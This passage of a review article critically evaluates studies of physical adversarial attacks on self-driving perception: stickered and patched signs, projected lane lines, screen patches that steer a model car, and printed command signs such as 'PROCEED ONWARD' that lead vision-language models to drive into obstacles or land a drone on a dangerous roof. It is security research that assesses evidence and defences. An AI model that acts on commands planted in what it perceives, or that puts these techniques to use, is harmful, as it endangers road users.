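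The exact figures may not be fully reliable. Each class had the same number of signs, so a network's overall accuracy should equal the average of its four class accuracies. For ResNet18 on clean signs, the reported overall accuracy is 91%, but the average is 96%. The other seven overall accuracies match their averages to within about one percentage point. Bi and Qu also counted an attack as successful whenever the correct class received a probability of 0.5 or less. With four classes, the correct one can receive 0.45 and still be the most probable, in which case the car would act correctly.

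The stickers may also have made some signs ambiguous. When Bi and Qu trained the networks only on photographs of stickered signs, the networks recognised only 50 to 70% of such signs. A sign with both a right arrow and a left arrow may have no clear meaning, even for a network trained on hundreds of examples. The drop in accuracy is too large for the scoring problems to explain, but it is not purely a measure of weakness in the networks.

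### Signs with words on them

Written instructions can mislead a car whose software can read text. *CHAI* ("command hijacking against embodied AI"; Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) attacked large vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in words. Some experimental driving systems use such a model to decide what the car should do next. The attack is a legible sign, and a program chooses its wording and colours by testing many versions on the model.

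For the physical test, the team used robot cars based on the Berkeley Autonomous Race Car, an open design. They parked one car in front of another, so that the correct command for the second car was to stop, and placed a printed sign, such as "PROCEED ONWARD", on or beside the parked car. They took photographs with the second car's camera, varying the lighting and the positions of the car and the sign. They then gave the photographs to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with downloadable weights, and asked each for a command.

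A separate digital test used software to add the sign to real street photographs from nuScenes, a public collection. The table shows how often each model gave the command the attacker wanted. The digital figures come from photographs that the program had not used to choose the sign.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot car, printed sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
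| Robot car, printed sign beside the obstacle | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |
| Street photographs, digital sign | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

Printing did not noticeably weaken the attack, although the scenes differ too much for a strict comparison. Printing and photographing probably degrade large letters less than the fine texture of an adversarial patch. InternVL sometimes output a command to proceed even when there was no sign, so the printed signs raised its error rate by 37 and 25 percentage points, much less than the raw figures.

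Burbano and colleagues say that an attack succeeds if the car moves forward and collides, but they calculated their percentages from the models' answers to photographs. The robot experiment is therefore a static test, and its results are frame-level success rates. They do not report how many collisions occurred or how fast the car drove. In a closed loop, a single "stop" in a later frame might prevent a crash.

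The team also removed the whole sign in the control, so the test could not separate the effect of the text from that of the paper. A blank sheet or a sign with irrelevant words would have done so. GPT-4o's explanations suggest that the text mattered, though such explanations do not always match the real cause of an answer. In one case, the model wrote that the car could collide if it moved forward, then cited the sign as a reason to think it was safe. The digital tests give firmer evidence. When a drone had to choose a roof to land on, signs with poorly chosen words misled GPT-4o 6% of the time, compared with 73% for the full method.

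The only closed-loop result with published figures comes from a simulated drone. It always landed on the safer of two roofs until the researchers added a sign reading "Safe to land" to the dangerous one, after which it landed on the dangerous roof in 92% of runs. Ismail's news report, *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026), attributes the driving attack's 81.8% success rate to a simulated test environment. That figure comes from the edited street photographs, so no car was moving, even in a simulator. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes the attack as hijacking a system's decision-making, which fits the evidence well.

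Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, told Ismail that the attack would matter only if a car relied on a single vision-language-action model for both sensing and control. An unnamed source at a self-driving company said in the same report that no production car did so at the time. Mobileye has a commercial interest in saying this, but its point about redundancy is sound. The robot test included no radar, map or second model that could have overruled the command to proceed.

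### Cars that steer themselves

*Beyond Crash* describes JackZebra, an attack meant to lead a self-driving car to a destination the attacker chooses. The attacker drives ahead of the victim car and uses a screen on the back of the lead vehicle to show patches that steer the victim left, right or straight on. In simulation, a rear camera on the lead vehicle also monitors the victim, and the screen switches to a stronger patch if the victim does not turn sharply enough.

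The physical test used a Donkey Car and, ahead of it, a second car carrying a phone that displayed the patches. The researchers told the Donkey Car always to go straight, then showed the patches in a fixed order. In the first of two indoor settings, its average steering angle was 20.5° to the left with the left patch, 5.3° to the left with the straight patch and 13.1° to the right with the right patch. Without a patch, it was 1.4° to the right. In the second setting, the average was 10.0° to the right with the right patch, 0.2° with the straight patch and 0.3° without a patch.

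The change of direction is good evidence that the patterns themselves had an effect. All the patches appeared on the same bright screen on the same car, so glare or the presence of an unfamiliar object cannot easily explain why the car steered left with one patch and right with another. The patches controlled the steering angle less precisely than the direction. In the first setting, the car steered almost 7° away from its normal direction with the straight patch, which would matter to an attacker who needs the victim to follow a particular road.

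*Beyond Crash* reports a much more ambitious attack in the CARLA simulator, which succeeded on 34 of 39 routes against each of two driving models. The attack counted as a success if the victim came within 6 metres of the attacker's chosen destination before time ran out. Routes had one to three intersections, and across both models the attack succeeded in 25 of 26 attempts on routes with one intersection and 20 of 26 on routes with three.

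The Donkey Car had no destination to reach or intersections to cross, and the patches changed on a schedule rather than in response to its movements. The two runs, which lasted about 18 and 12 seconds, show that one small car's steering responded to patches on a real screen. The attack requires this response, but the runs did not test whether an attacker could hijack a route. The study reports a "hijacking compliance rate" of 100% for both physical settings, which could mislead readers. In the simulator, this rate measures how far the victim travelled along the attacker's route, while for the Donkey Car it means only that the car completed the sequence of patches.

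*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* tested false lane lines from a projector. The researchers used two robot cars, a JetRacer and a Yahboom X3, but published measurements only from the X3. A neural network used the lower half of each camera image to compute a point for the car to steer towards. The car drove normally for five seconds, then the projector cast false lines on the track for eight. The team repeated this ten times.

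The steering deviation is how far the steering value moved from its average in runs without an attack, measured on the software's own scale rather than in degrees. The mean deviation was 0.274 with the projected lines (standard deviation 0.125) and 0.018 in the normal runs. The published 95% confidence interval of 0.226 to 0.322 looks too narrow, because ten trials with that standard deviation should give an interval of about 0.18 to 0.36. Even the wider interval is far above the normal value, so the lines clearly affected the steering.

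The same study's digital attacks altered data inside the car's software. A single-step change to the pixels caused a mean deviation of 0.272, a ten-step version 0.419, a synthetic picture in place of the camera image 0.342, and overwriting the network's output 0.723. The projector therefore matched the simplest pixel attack on this measure without access to the computer. But the measure ignores direction, so a car that wobbles from side to side can score the same as one that pulls steadily off the track.

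*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* lists several limitations, including that the team did not measure the car's true path, lane departures or collisions. The study also reports no result for a plain patch of projected light, which would have separated the effect of the lines from that of a suddenly brighter floor. At the stated speed of 1 to 2 metres per second, the car would have covered 8 to 16 metres during the attack phase. One projector can seldom light that much track, so the average may include frames in which the car had already passed the false lines.

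### Comparing the cars

All five teams worked indoors, but their test cars differ in ways that affect the results. Quanser's product page, *QCar*, describes a 1:10 vehicle that is 39 centimetres long, weighs 2.7 kilograms and has cameras with 160° lenses. *Beyond Crash* bases its Donkey Car on a kit described in Waveshare's *PiRacer, AI Racing Robot Powered by Raspberry Pi 4, Supports DonkeyCar Project*. The kit also has a 160° camera, and its front wheels steer like a road car's.

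| Study | Car | Camera | Speed | Where the model ran | What the car faced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'Urso and colleagues | QCar, 1:10 | 160° lens | Stationary | On the car | Printed stop sign, width not reported |
| Bi and Qu | Self-built model car | One camera | Not reported | On the car | 16 signs with stickers, size not reported |
| Burbano and colleagues | Berkeley race car design | One front camera | Not reported | GPT-4o online, InternVL on a desktop computer | Printed text, size not reported |
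| *Beyond Crash* | Donkey Car | 1920 × 1080 pixels | Not reported | On a server, over WiFi | Phone screen |
| *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* | Yahboom X3 | 640 × 480 pixels | 1–2 m/s | On the car | Projected lane lines |

None of the three teams that used signs reports whether the signs matched the car's scale. Quanser sells small signs to match the QCar, and a 75-centimetre stop sign at 1:10 scale would be 7.5 centimetres wide. From 30 centimetres away, through a 160° lens, it would fill 1 or 2% of the image. Yet D'Urso and colleagues state that their large patch alone filled about 14% of the image. Unless they cropped the image first, the patch must have been at least 20 centimetres wide, and the sign far too big for the car's scale.

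The test sign is smaller than a real stop sign, so each distance in the experiment corresponds to a longer distance on a real road. In the QCar's closest view, the sign looks as large as a real one would from less than a metre away. The farthest position, at 0.90 metres, would correspond to less than 3 metres on a real road, where a moving car should already have braked. The optimised patches had lost nearly all their effect at 0.90 metres. If this estimate is right, the experiment did not cover the distances at which a car has to detect a stop sign.

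Text on an oversized sign is also easier to read. An A4 sheet next to a 1:10 car represents a board about 3 metres by 2, which is closer in size to a billboard than to a traffic sign. Burbano and colleagues do not give the size of their paper, so we can infer little from their success rates about how large a roadside sign would have to be. A phone on the back of a small car is more realistic. At 1:10, a screen 15 centimetres wide represents one 1.5 metres wide, which would fit on the back of a van.

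Wide-angle lenses have the opposite effect because they spread the same number of pixels over a larger view. Compared with a 60° camera of the same resolution, a 160° camera has to be about two and a half times closer to a sign to record it in the same detail. A patch that works only at short range on a robot car might therefore work from farther away with a narrower lens and a sign of the same size. The detector would also get a clearer image of the sign itself, so the attack would not necessarily be more dangerous.

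The computer's location matters once the car moves. At 2 metres per second, a car travels 20 centimetres during a 100-millisecond delay, equivalent to 2 metres on a full-size road at 1:10 scale. The X3 study treats 100 milliseconds as the longest acceptable delay between camera and motor. The Donkey Car sent every image over WiFi and waited for a steering command, but *Beyond Crash* does not report how long this took. A slow reply could make the car respond late to a patch and keep turning after the patch had changed.

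The X3's wheels also differ from a road car's. They have rollers around the rim that let the vehicle slide sideways, so the same steering error can send it along a different path from a car with ordinary tyres. The JetRacer steers with its front wheels and would have been the better model of a road car, but the researchers took their measurements on the X3 because its faster computer could handle the digital attacks.

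## Small cars compared with their simulators

The Donkey Car that faced JackZebra's phone screen didn't drive the same routes as the simulated car, so the two results can't be compared directly. The reality gap is the difference between results in a simulator and results with physical sensors and vehicles. Measuring it requires the same track, disturbance and definition of failure in both settings. Two studies ran such matched tests with a small car and a digital copy of it, but only the first included adversarial attacks.

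### 642 laps on a track and its copy

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, drove a 1:16 Donkey Car around an indoor track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide. The car's top speed was 1.4 metres per second, equivalent to 81 or 20 km/h for a full-size car, depending on the scaling rule. They built a copy of the room in the Donkey Car simulator, using a photograph of the real track for the road surface, and gave the virtual camera the same height, 160° field of view and frame rate as the real one.

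Three neural networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, took turns steering. Each converts a camera image directly into a steering angle, and Chauffeur also uses information from the previous 100 images. The researchers drove 30 laps by hand in each world and trained the networks to imitate them. As a benign control, every trained network then drove 50 laps without leaving its track.

In 570 of the 642 test laps, software degraded the camera images as the car drove. It applied 19 ordinary corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five strengths each. In the other 72 laps, which were adversarial, the software added the same pattern to each image it altered, computed to push the steering left or right. It applied the pattern at one of two strengths, either for the whole lap or only near one of the four curves. The table counts a lap as failed if the car left the track,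 even if it later returned.

| Driving network | Adversarial, simulator | Adversarial, physical car | Corruptions, simulator | Corruptions, physical car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 12 of 12 failed | 12 of 12 | 57 of 95 | 66 of 95 |
| Chauffeur | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 63 of 95 | 68 of 95 |
| Epoch | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 77 of 95 | 72 of 95 |
| All three | 32 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 197 of 285 | 206 of 285 |

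### Does simulation overstate attacks?

Stocco and colleagues conclude that attacks in a simulator tend to overestimate failures. They suggest that real images are noisier and more varied, which makes them harder to attack than clean computer graphics. The totals fit this explanation, but Chauffeur accounts for eight of the ten extra failures in the simulator. Excluding Chauffeur, the attacks succeeded in 24 of 24 simulated laps and 22 of 24 physical ones. With Epoch, the physical car still usually got further round the track before failing than the simulated one. DAVE-2 failed every lap in both settings, so noise in real images did not visibly protect it.

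The attack on the physical car was digital. Software added the pattern after the camera had taken the picture, so the pattern was never printed or photographed. It also covered the whole image and stayed in the same position, unlike a patch on a road or sign.

The physical laps therefore tested whether a digital attack still works on real images and a real, moving car. Printing would probably weaken an attack further, so simulators may well overstate the success of patches too. But the 22 failures in 36 laps can't be used to estimate how often a printed patch would work.

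Stocco and colleagues also trained separate networks for the simulator and the track, which is a second problem for the comparison. The two versions of Chauffeur had the same design but were trained on different images, and the attack method computed its patterns from each network's own training images. The network, the pattern, the scenery and the car's mechanics therefore all differed between the simulator and the track, and any of these differences could explain why Chauffeur failed eight laps in one and none in the other.

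The number of laps makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Chauffeur's 12 physical laps tested one trained network against one pattern per direction, varying only the attack's strength and where it began. A second network trained on the same images might have been easier to attack. Several training runs each for the physical car and the simulator would have shown how much robustness varies by chance. Using the same network in both would have removed one difference between them.

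Stocco and colleagues also found that no attack did more harm on the physical car than in the simulator, and they argue from this that developers can reliably test such attacks in simulation alone. However, the simulator poorly predicted the effect of the attacks on Chauffeur. The finding is also limited to these networks and this kind of digital attack, and it does not show that a simulator would not underestimate the harm from an object placed in the scene.

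### Blur, brightness and the car's path

Ordinary corruptions, by contrast, did more harm on the physical car than in the simulator. The number of failed laps rose only from 197 to 206, and Epoch failed slightly fewer laps on the physical car. Severe failures, in which the car left the track and could not return, rose more, from 152 laps to 191.

The extra failures came from two groups of corruptions. Changes to brightness, contrast or colour saturation caused failures in 27 of 45 simulated laps and 38 of 45 physical ones. Blur caused failures in 54 of 75 simulated laps and 62 of 75 physical ones. Noise, weather and reduced resolution together caused slightly fewer failures on the physical car, 106 in 165 laps compared with 116 in simulation.

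Real images already contain some blur and uneven light, so the added corruption may have pushed them further from what the networks had learned. If so, a test that adds digital blur to clean graphics will underestimate the effect of the same blur on real camera images. The networks' separate training may also explain the difference.

The cars' paths also differed when nothing disturbed the images. A simulator gives its car's exact position, but the physical car had no position sensor, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate how far the car was from the middle of the road. They trained it on simulated pictures that another network had made look real. Its average error on real images was 2.3 centimetres, about 4% of the road's width.

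The steering angles had statistically indistinguishable distributions in the simulator and the physical world, but the cars' positions on the road did not. The physical car took a less smooth path, with sharper corrections, and its motors responded with a delay that the simulator lacked. Stocco and colleagues point out that they would have wrongly concluded from steering angles alone that the driving transferred well. This weakens the case for judging an attack by the requested steering angle, as in the paper-road test of the dirty road patch.

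Of the three networks, Chauffeur showed the largest difference in position between the simulator and the track. Because it drove differently in the two settings even without an attack, image noise alone is less likely to explain why it also responded differently to an attack.

Completing a lap in the simulator did not reliably predict success on the track either. The physical car failed in 25 of the 86 conditions that the simulated cars passed. The researchers checked whether each network's uncertainty could predict these failures. They measured uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and recording how much its steering varied for the same image. If they had repeated only the conditions with above-median uncertainty on the track, they would have skipped 44 physical tests and missed four of the 25 failures. They estimated that this would save about 13 hours, but at their average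 of five minutes per test, 44 tests would take less than four hours.

### Half a simulator

Researchers can also replace only part of the physical test. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared four arrangements of a Donkey Car:

- In pure simulation, the car, the sensors and the surroundings are all virtual.
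- In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a physical car drives, but its software receives simulated sensor data. A tracking system measures the car's position so that the simulator can draw the matching view.
- In a mixed-reality test, the software receives data from the car's own sensors, with virtual objects added.
- In a physical test, the car, the sensors and the obstacles are all real.

The car had a camera and a depth sensor with a range of 5 metres. Four motion-capture cameras tracked the car to within a millimetre. The researchers tested two driving systems. One was a version of DAVE-2 that steered from camera images. The other was a modular system that found obstacles with the depth sensor, planned a path around them and followed it.

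Unlike in *Mind the Gap!*, the same trained network drove in all four arrangements. The researchers trained it on about 180,000 samples from real laps in one of their two test rooms, a laboratory 6 metres square with a looping track of seven curves. The easy scenario there had two obstacles on straight stretches, while the hard one had the first obstacle on a curve and the second just after it. The other room was larger and more cluttered, with a different floor, thinner lane markings and no centre line.

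The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the road. The researchers skipped vehicle-in-the-loop tests in the second room because they expected the new surroundings to affect mainly sensing.

| Scenario and driving system | Physical | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, either system | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, camera network | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
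| Hard, modular system | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, camera network | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| New room, modular system | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

In the hard scenario, the simulator produced five failures of the camera network that did not occur in the physical test, and it missed all of the same network's failures in the new room. Mixed reality gave the same number of failures as the physical test in every row.

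The samples are small, and the 4 of 8 is not a reliable estimate of a failure rate because the number of runs depended on the results. The researchers ran each physical scenario in the first room at least five times and continued until they had at least four successes. The agreement between mixed reality and the physical test is still convincing, because the modular system hit obstacles at the same place in both.

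### Sensing mattered more than steering

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco conclude that differences in sensing affected driving more than differences in actuation (how the car responds to steering, throttle and brake commands). The clearest evidence comes from the camera network, which in the hard scenario failed every run with simulated images, whether the car was virtual or physical, and passed every run with real images.

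The researchers measured how far the path in each test setup strayed from the physical car's path using the Fréchet distance, which compares two paths point by point in the order of travel. In the hard scenario, the distance was 3.25 metres in simulation, 3.55 metres with a physical car and simulated images, and 0.30 metres in mixed reality. Replacing the virtual car with a real one therefore brought no improvement until the images were real too.

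They also tested the modular system by giving its planner the exact positions of the obstacles. All eight physical runs and all eight simulated runs then succeeded, and the distance between the simulated and physical paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The earlier failures had come from the obstacle detection, which worked almost perfectly in the simulator.

The simulator's mechanics were not accurate, however. Its car's left-turn radius was 0.81 metres smaller than the physical car's 1.79 metres, an error of 45%, while the error for right turns was 14%. The published throttle figures contradict each other, since the simulated car reportedly travelled 30% further in the same time at a much lower average speed. The vehicle-in-the-loop test removed nearly all the steering error, but close agreement was to be expected because the test used the same physical car that served as the reference.

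The ranking of the two causes may depend on the set-up. The physical car averaged only 0.61 metres per second in the throttle tests, and errors in braking or grip matter more at higher speeds. The camera network was also trained only on real images, which puts any simulator at a disadvantage. A network trained on both real and simulated images might have driven better in the simulator. In the obstacle tests, the simulated images scored 0.21 for structural similarity to the real ones and the mixed-reality images scored 0.93, where 1 means identical. The researchers acknowledge that their simple graphics may have exaggerated the gap.

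### What carries over to printed patches

The experiment included no attacks, so its failure rates don't measure how often a patch works. The finding about sensing is still relevant, because a patch acts on the car through its camera. If a simulator's images are unrealistic enough to change how a network drives past a plain obstacle, they could also change its response to an adversarial pattern, and the simulation could overstate or understate the patch's effect.

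A vehicle-in-the-loop test cannot evaluate a printed patch because the software never receives the real camera's images. A mixed-reality test can, but only if the patch is in the real part of the scene. A virtual patch added to the camera images is a digital overlay, even though the car is moving.

The virtual objects also did not appear exactly where they should have. The researchers compared the outlines of virtual obstacles with those of real ones in the same places, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap was 0.90 for a single obstacle 120 centimetres ahead, but only 0.29 for a pair 160 centimetres ahead, one on each side. A detector may still recognise a box drawn slightly out of place, but an adversarial pattern's effect can depend on fine detail and on its position relative to a sign or lane line.

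Neither study combined a printed patch on the real track with a virtual pedestrian or oncoming car where the attack is meant to cause a collision. This would be a better setup for patch tests because the camera would capture the patch through a real lens, the steering would respond to it, and nothing would be damaged.

### From the small car to the road

Both studies use a small car in a room as the "real world", so they measure the gap between a simulator and a model car, not the gap between a model car and a road vehicle. Xu and colleagues treat these gaps as separate problems in their roadmap for small testbeds. They list what changes between a model car and a road vehicle, including perception, actuation and how the vehicle finds its position. The modular system, for example, relied on motion-capture cameras for positioning, which public roads don't have. Xu and colleagues suggest a software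 layer that adjusts commands for the different dynamics of small and large vehicles, and they call for measures of how well results carry over between scales.

Hardly anyone has studied the second step. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) classified 235 peer-reviewed studies of the reality gap. Seventy-six used full-size vehicles and nine used small ones. Only one examined whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute for a full-size one, and according to the survey's equipment list, that study used a small vehicle but no full-size one. The warning that physical tests on small cars do not by themselves establish transfer to large ones comes from someone who runs such tests, since Stocco co-wrote this survey and both experiments above.

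Petrović, the first author on that single study, had earlier examined the Donkey Car in a master's thesis, *Donkey Car platform for autonomous driving research* (2023). Petrović scored the car on its driving, sensors, cost, documentation and several other qualities, none of which measures agreement with a full-size car, and judged it acceptable for small-scale research.

Other related work does not show whether a small vehicle predicts how a large one would behave in the same scene. Samak, Samak and Krovi (2024), in *Towards Validation of Autonomous Vehicles Across Scales using an Integrated Digital Twin*, built digital copies of four vehicles at three scales and ran common driving software on all of them, but gave each vehicle a goal suited to its own surroundings. The survey *Autonomous Vehicles on the Edge* (2022) lists reasons to expect differences between small and full-size racing cars,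 including their sensors, computers and chassis stiffness. *Reduced Scale Mobile Robots for Autonomous Driving Research* (2025), a review of experiments with small robot vehicles, recommends the transfer of driving algorithms to real vehicles as a topic for future research.

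## Tests with full-size vehicles

A test with a full-size vehicle can show how a printed pattern affects a road car, which tests with a small car or its simulator cannot. But moving to a full-size car usually changes the software too. In most scaled tests, researchers attack a perception model they can inspect, whereas most cars on sale run software that outsiders cannot see.

### Altered signs and commercial cars

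Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, carried out the first large test of printed patches against commercial cars. They borrowed or rented four recent models that show traffic signs to the driver on a display. The four were among five candidates, the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but the researchers do not reveal which car gave which result because of an agreement with the manufacturers.

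The team chose three published attacks that use patches to hide a sign from a detector: RP₂ (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). The inventors of each had already shown transfer attacks with printed patterns, but none had released their code, so the team rebuilt the attacks with the inventors' advice. Against research models, the rebuilt RP₂ succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% in the original paper), SIB 84.5% (60.5%) and FTE 98.7% (98.8%). Poor copying is therefore unlikely to explain later failures.

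For each attack, the team computed patches on two research detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits; one did both. This gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car.

The tests took place on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, in light of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. A driver started about 50 metres from the sign, farther than any of the cars needed to detect an unaltered sign, and drove past it at 5 mph (8 km/h), the speed limit on the roof. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit on passing it. This measure is drive-level, but the test was static because the driver controlled the car throughout.

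The cars displayed the unaltered signs in all 15 control runs. The team drove each attack combination three times. Two of the 30 combinations worked every time and the other 28 never did, a success rate of 6.67%. The transfer rates in the original papers averaged 51.6%.

Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car. One used an RP₂ patch computed on Faster R-CNN, and the other used a SIB patch computed on YOLOv5. FTE never worked, although it had once succeeded against an unnamed commercial car and had the highest transfer rate in the original papers (89.8%, compared with 18.9% for RP₂, the lowest). Results on research models were a poor guide to which attack would work on a car, though two successes are too few to rank the attacks anew.

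Three runs give little information about any single combination, because a patch that works half the time will still fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. The overall pattern is more informative, because all three runs gave the same result for each of the 30 combinations, which would be almost impossible if luck played a large part in every run. Testing a new patch or another car would probably have added more than extra laps with the same patch. Three repetitions already took over two hours per car, and the daylight would have changed during a longer session.

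Wang and colleagues did not test a plain patch as a baseline for the effect of covering part of the stop sign. The vulnerable car still recognised the sign with the four other attack patches on it. If the patches covered similar areas, this makes covering part of the sign a less likely explanation for the two successes.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is too high because it counts the sales of all five brands on their list, although they tested only four cars, each a single model. Two patches fooled one of the two cars that recognised stop signs, but no patch fooled the other, so it is risky to assume that all of a brand's models would react alike.

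*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) reported a much higher success rate. The researchers, who worked for the car-electronics company Harman, altered speed-limit signs so that a car would read the wrong number. Their grey patterns covered the face of the sign and could pass for wear or sun damage. The researchers could see the car's final output but not its software.

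The researchers first displayed about 1,500 designs on a television and photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles. They kept designs that misled a second network in more than 90% of the views in which it read the unaltered sign correctly. About 100 passed, and the researchers picked a smaller set by hand to print at full size. The tests with the car used only these printed signs.

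The car then drove laps of a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h, past altered and unaltered signs. About 40% of the altered signs fooled it, and those signs did so on almost every lap. As on the car-park roof, the outcome depended mainly on the sign rather than on chance.

The 40% success rate is for preselected designs, while the 6.67% rate covers every patch Wang and colleagues made for their test. Morgulis and colleagues initially expected fewer than 5% of their designs to transfer. They did not print a sample of the rejected designs, so their results don't show how much the television test raised the success rate.

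The two teams also scored tests in which the car showed nothing in opposite ways. Morgulis and colleagues recorded a failed attack, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable response, while Wang and colleagues recorded a success, because their patches were meant to hide the sign. The 2019 team also counted it as a success when the car's sign recognition unexpectedly froze for about a minute. The gap between 6.67% and 40% therefore does not show that cars became harder to fool between the two studies.

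### Steering a real car

A person drove in both sign tests. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes a demonstration in which small stickers on the road led a Tesla towards the wrong side.

The laboratory had broken into the car's driving computer, so it could feed images to the lane-detection network and read the output. When the researchers digitally added three small squares to a camera image, the network detected a lane line with high confidence. They then put stickers on the ground at a junction and switched on Autosteer, Tesla's automatic steering. The car treated the stickers as a continuation of its right-hand lane line and steered into the oncoming lane.

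This was a closed-loop test with a physical attack and a production car, a combination the scaled tests lack. It was a single demonstration with no published success rate, so it proves that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

The junction probably helped, since the painted lines stop there. Sato and colleagues later tested a stronger version of the idea by digitally drawing solid white lines into recorded drives on roads that already had lane lines. Within a 12-metre stretch, the best false lines they could find moved OpenPilot out of its lane in 2.5% of scenarios, compared with 66% for their dirty road patch. OpenPilot and Autopilot are different systems, but the result suggests that a few stickers would be much less effective beside real markings.

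Tencent Keen Security Lab also found it hard to hide an existing lane line. Patches around the left-hand line removed it from the car's display, but the researchers expected a driver to notice such conspicuous patches. In another test, they started the car's automatic wipers by showing an image on a television. They could not reproduce their digital noise physically, so they used the car's response to choose the images. This test used a screen rather than a print, and it depended on access that an ordinary attacker would not have.

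In a statement published by Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla replied that the lane test was not a real-world concern because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so. Tesla was arguing about the consequences of the error and did not dispute that it occurred. Its argument is weaker if the driver has little time to react. Several researchers from the same laboratory continued the work in *Too Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2021), where they again misled a real vehicle in its auto-steer mode.

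To test a later part of the chain, Sato and colleagues installed OpenPilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry and drove at about 45 km/h on a little-used dead-end road. Cardboard boxes just outside the lane represented a barrier or oncoming traffic. They injected their recorded attack at the lane network's output instead of laying a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten attacked runs, five times with its front and five times with its side. It did not touch them in any of the ten runs without the attack.

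The team used the real car to check safety functions that their simulator lacked. The lane departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same false lane lines. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten attacked runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 6 metres from the boxes. Automatic emergency braking never intervened. Sato and colleagues suggest that Toyota set it to act only when a collision is extremely likely. The choice of obstacle may also have affected the result. Cardboard reflects radar weakly and a box does not look like a car, so the brakes might have responded to a lorry.

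The ten collisions show what happens when the lane network's output is wrong for long enough, but not how often a printed patch would make it wrong. The test was also not fully closed-loop, because a recording cannot respond to the car's position, whereas a real patch changes in appearance as the car drifts and disappears from view once the car has passed it. The recording also came from the simulator's 70-metre patch, which a car at 45 km/h takes 5.6 seconds to cross, compared with about one second for the patch in the miniature.

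Nobody appears to have driven a self-steering car over a full-size print of the dirty road patch. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), a later study of patches and OpenPilot, also relied on simulation because of cost and safety.

### Cars that only carry the camera

Some tests use a real car only to move a camera. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, a pedestrian stood still with a patch printed on A4 paper on their chest while a car carrying a phone camera approached from 20 metres away at about 7 km/h. The team later ran research detectors on the video.

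With blank paper in place of the patch, as a baseline for occlusion, the detector recognised the pedestrian with a confidence above 0.9. With the patch, a small detector called YOLOv4-tiny missed the pedestrian continuously for 2.30 seconds, from about 4 metres away until the end of the approach, so the pattern had an effect beyond occlusion. Three older patches produced gaps in detection of 0.17 to 0.40 seconds.

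The 2.30 seconds depend on the car's slow speed. The car covered about 4.5 metres in that time at 7 km/h, and would cover the same distance in 0.3 seconds at 50 km/h.

The researchers concentrated on short range because they considered misses at longer distances unlikely to be dangerous. That is reasonable at 7 km/h, when a car with a tyre friction coefficient of 0.7 can stop in about 30 centimetres. From 50 km/h, the same car needs about 14 metres even if it brakes instantly. A detector that first loses the pedestrian at 4 metres has therefore detected them while the car could still stop. A shorter gap in detection at 15 metres could do more harm, but a measure based on the longest gap would give it less weight.

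Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, placed printed patches in outdoor scenes with vehicles and people. They report high physical success rates but support them with example images rather than counts. The images show that the patches can work on real objects, but not how often, because readers do not know how many attempts failed.

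### Light, distance, speed and weather

The table compares the conditions in the main full-size tests with those on the two printed miniature roads. It gives distances at full scale.

| Test | Scale | Light | Distance | Speed | Software under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues, road patch | 1:12 | 15–1,210 lux | 5–9 m | Stationary | OpenPilot, open source |
| Cao and colleagues, traffic cone | 1:6.67 | Indoors | 3–3.5 m | Stationary | Apollo, open source |
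| Wang and colleagues, signs | 1:1 | 25,000–30,000 lux | About 50 m to 0 | 8 km/h | Four closed commercial systems |
| Morgulis and colleagues, signs | 1:1 | Daylight over several hours | Whole approach | 30–70 km/h | One closed commercial system |
| *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, pedestrian | 1:1 | Outdoors | 20 m to 0 | 7 km/h | Research detectors on recorded video |
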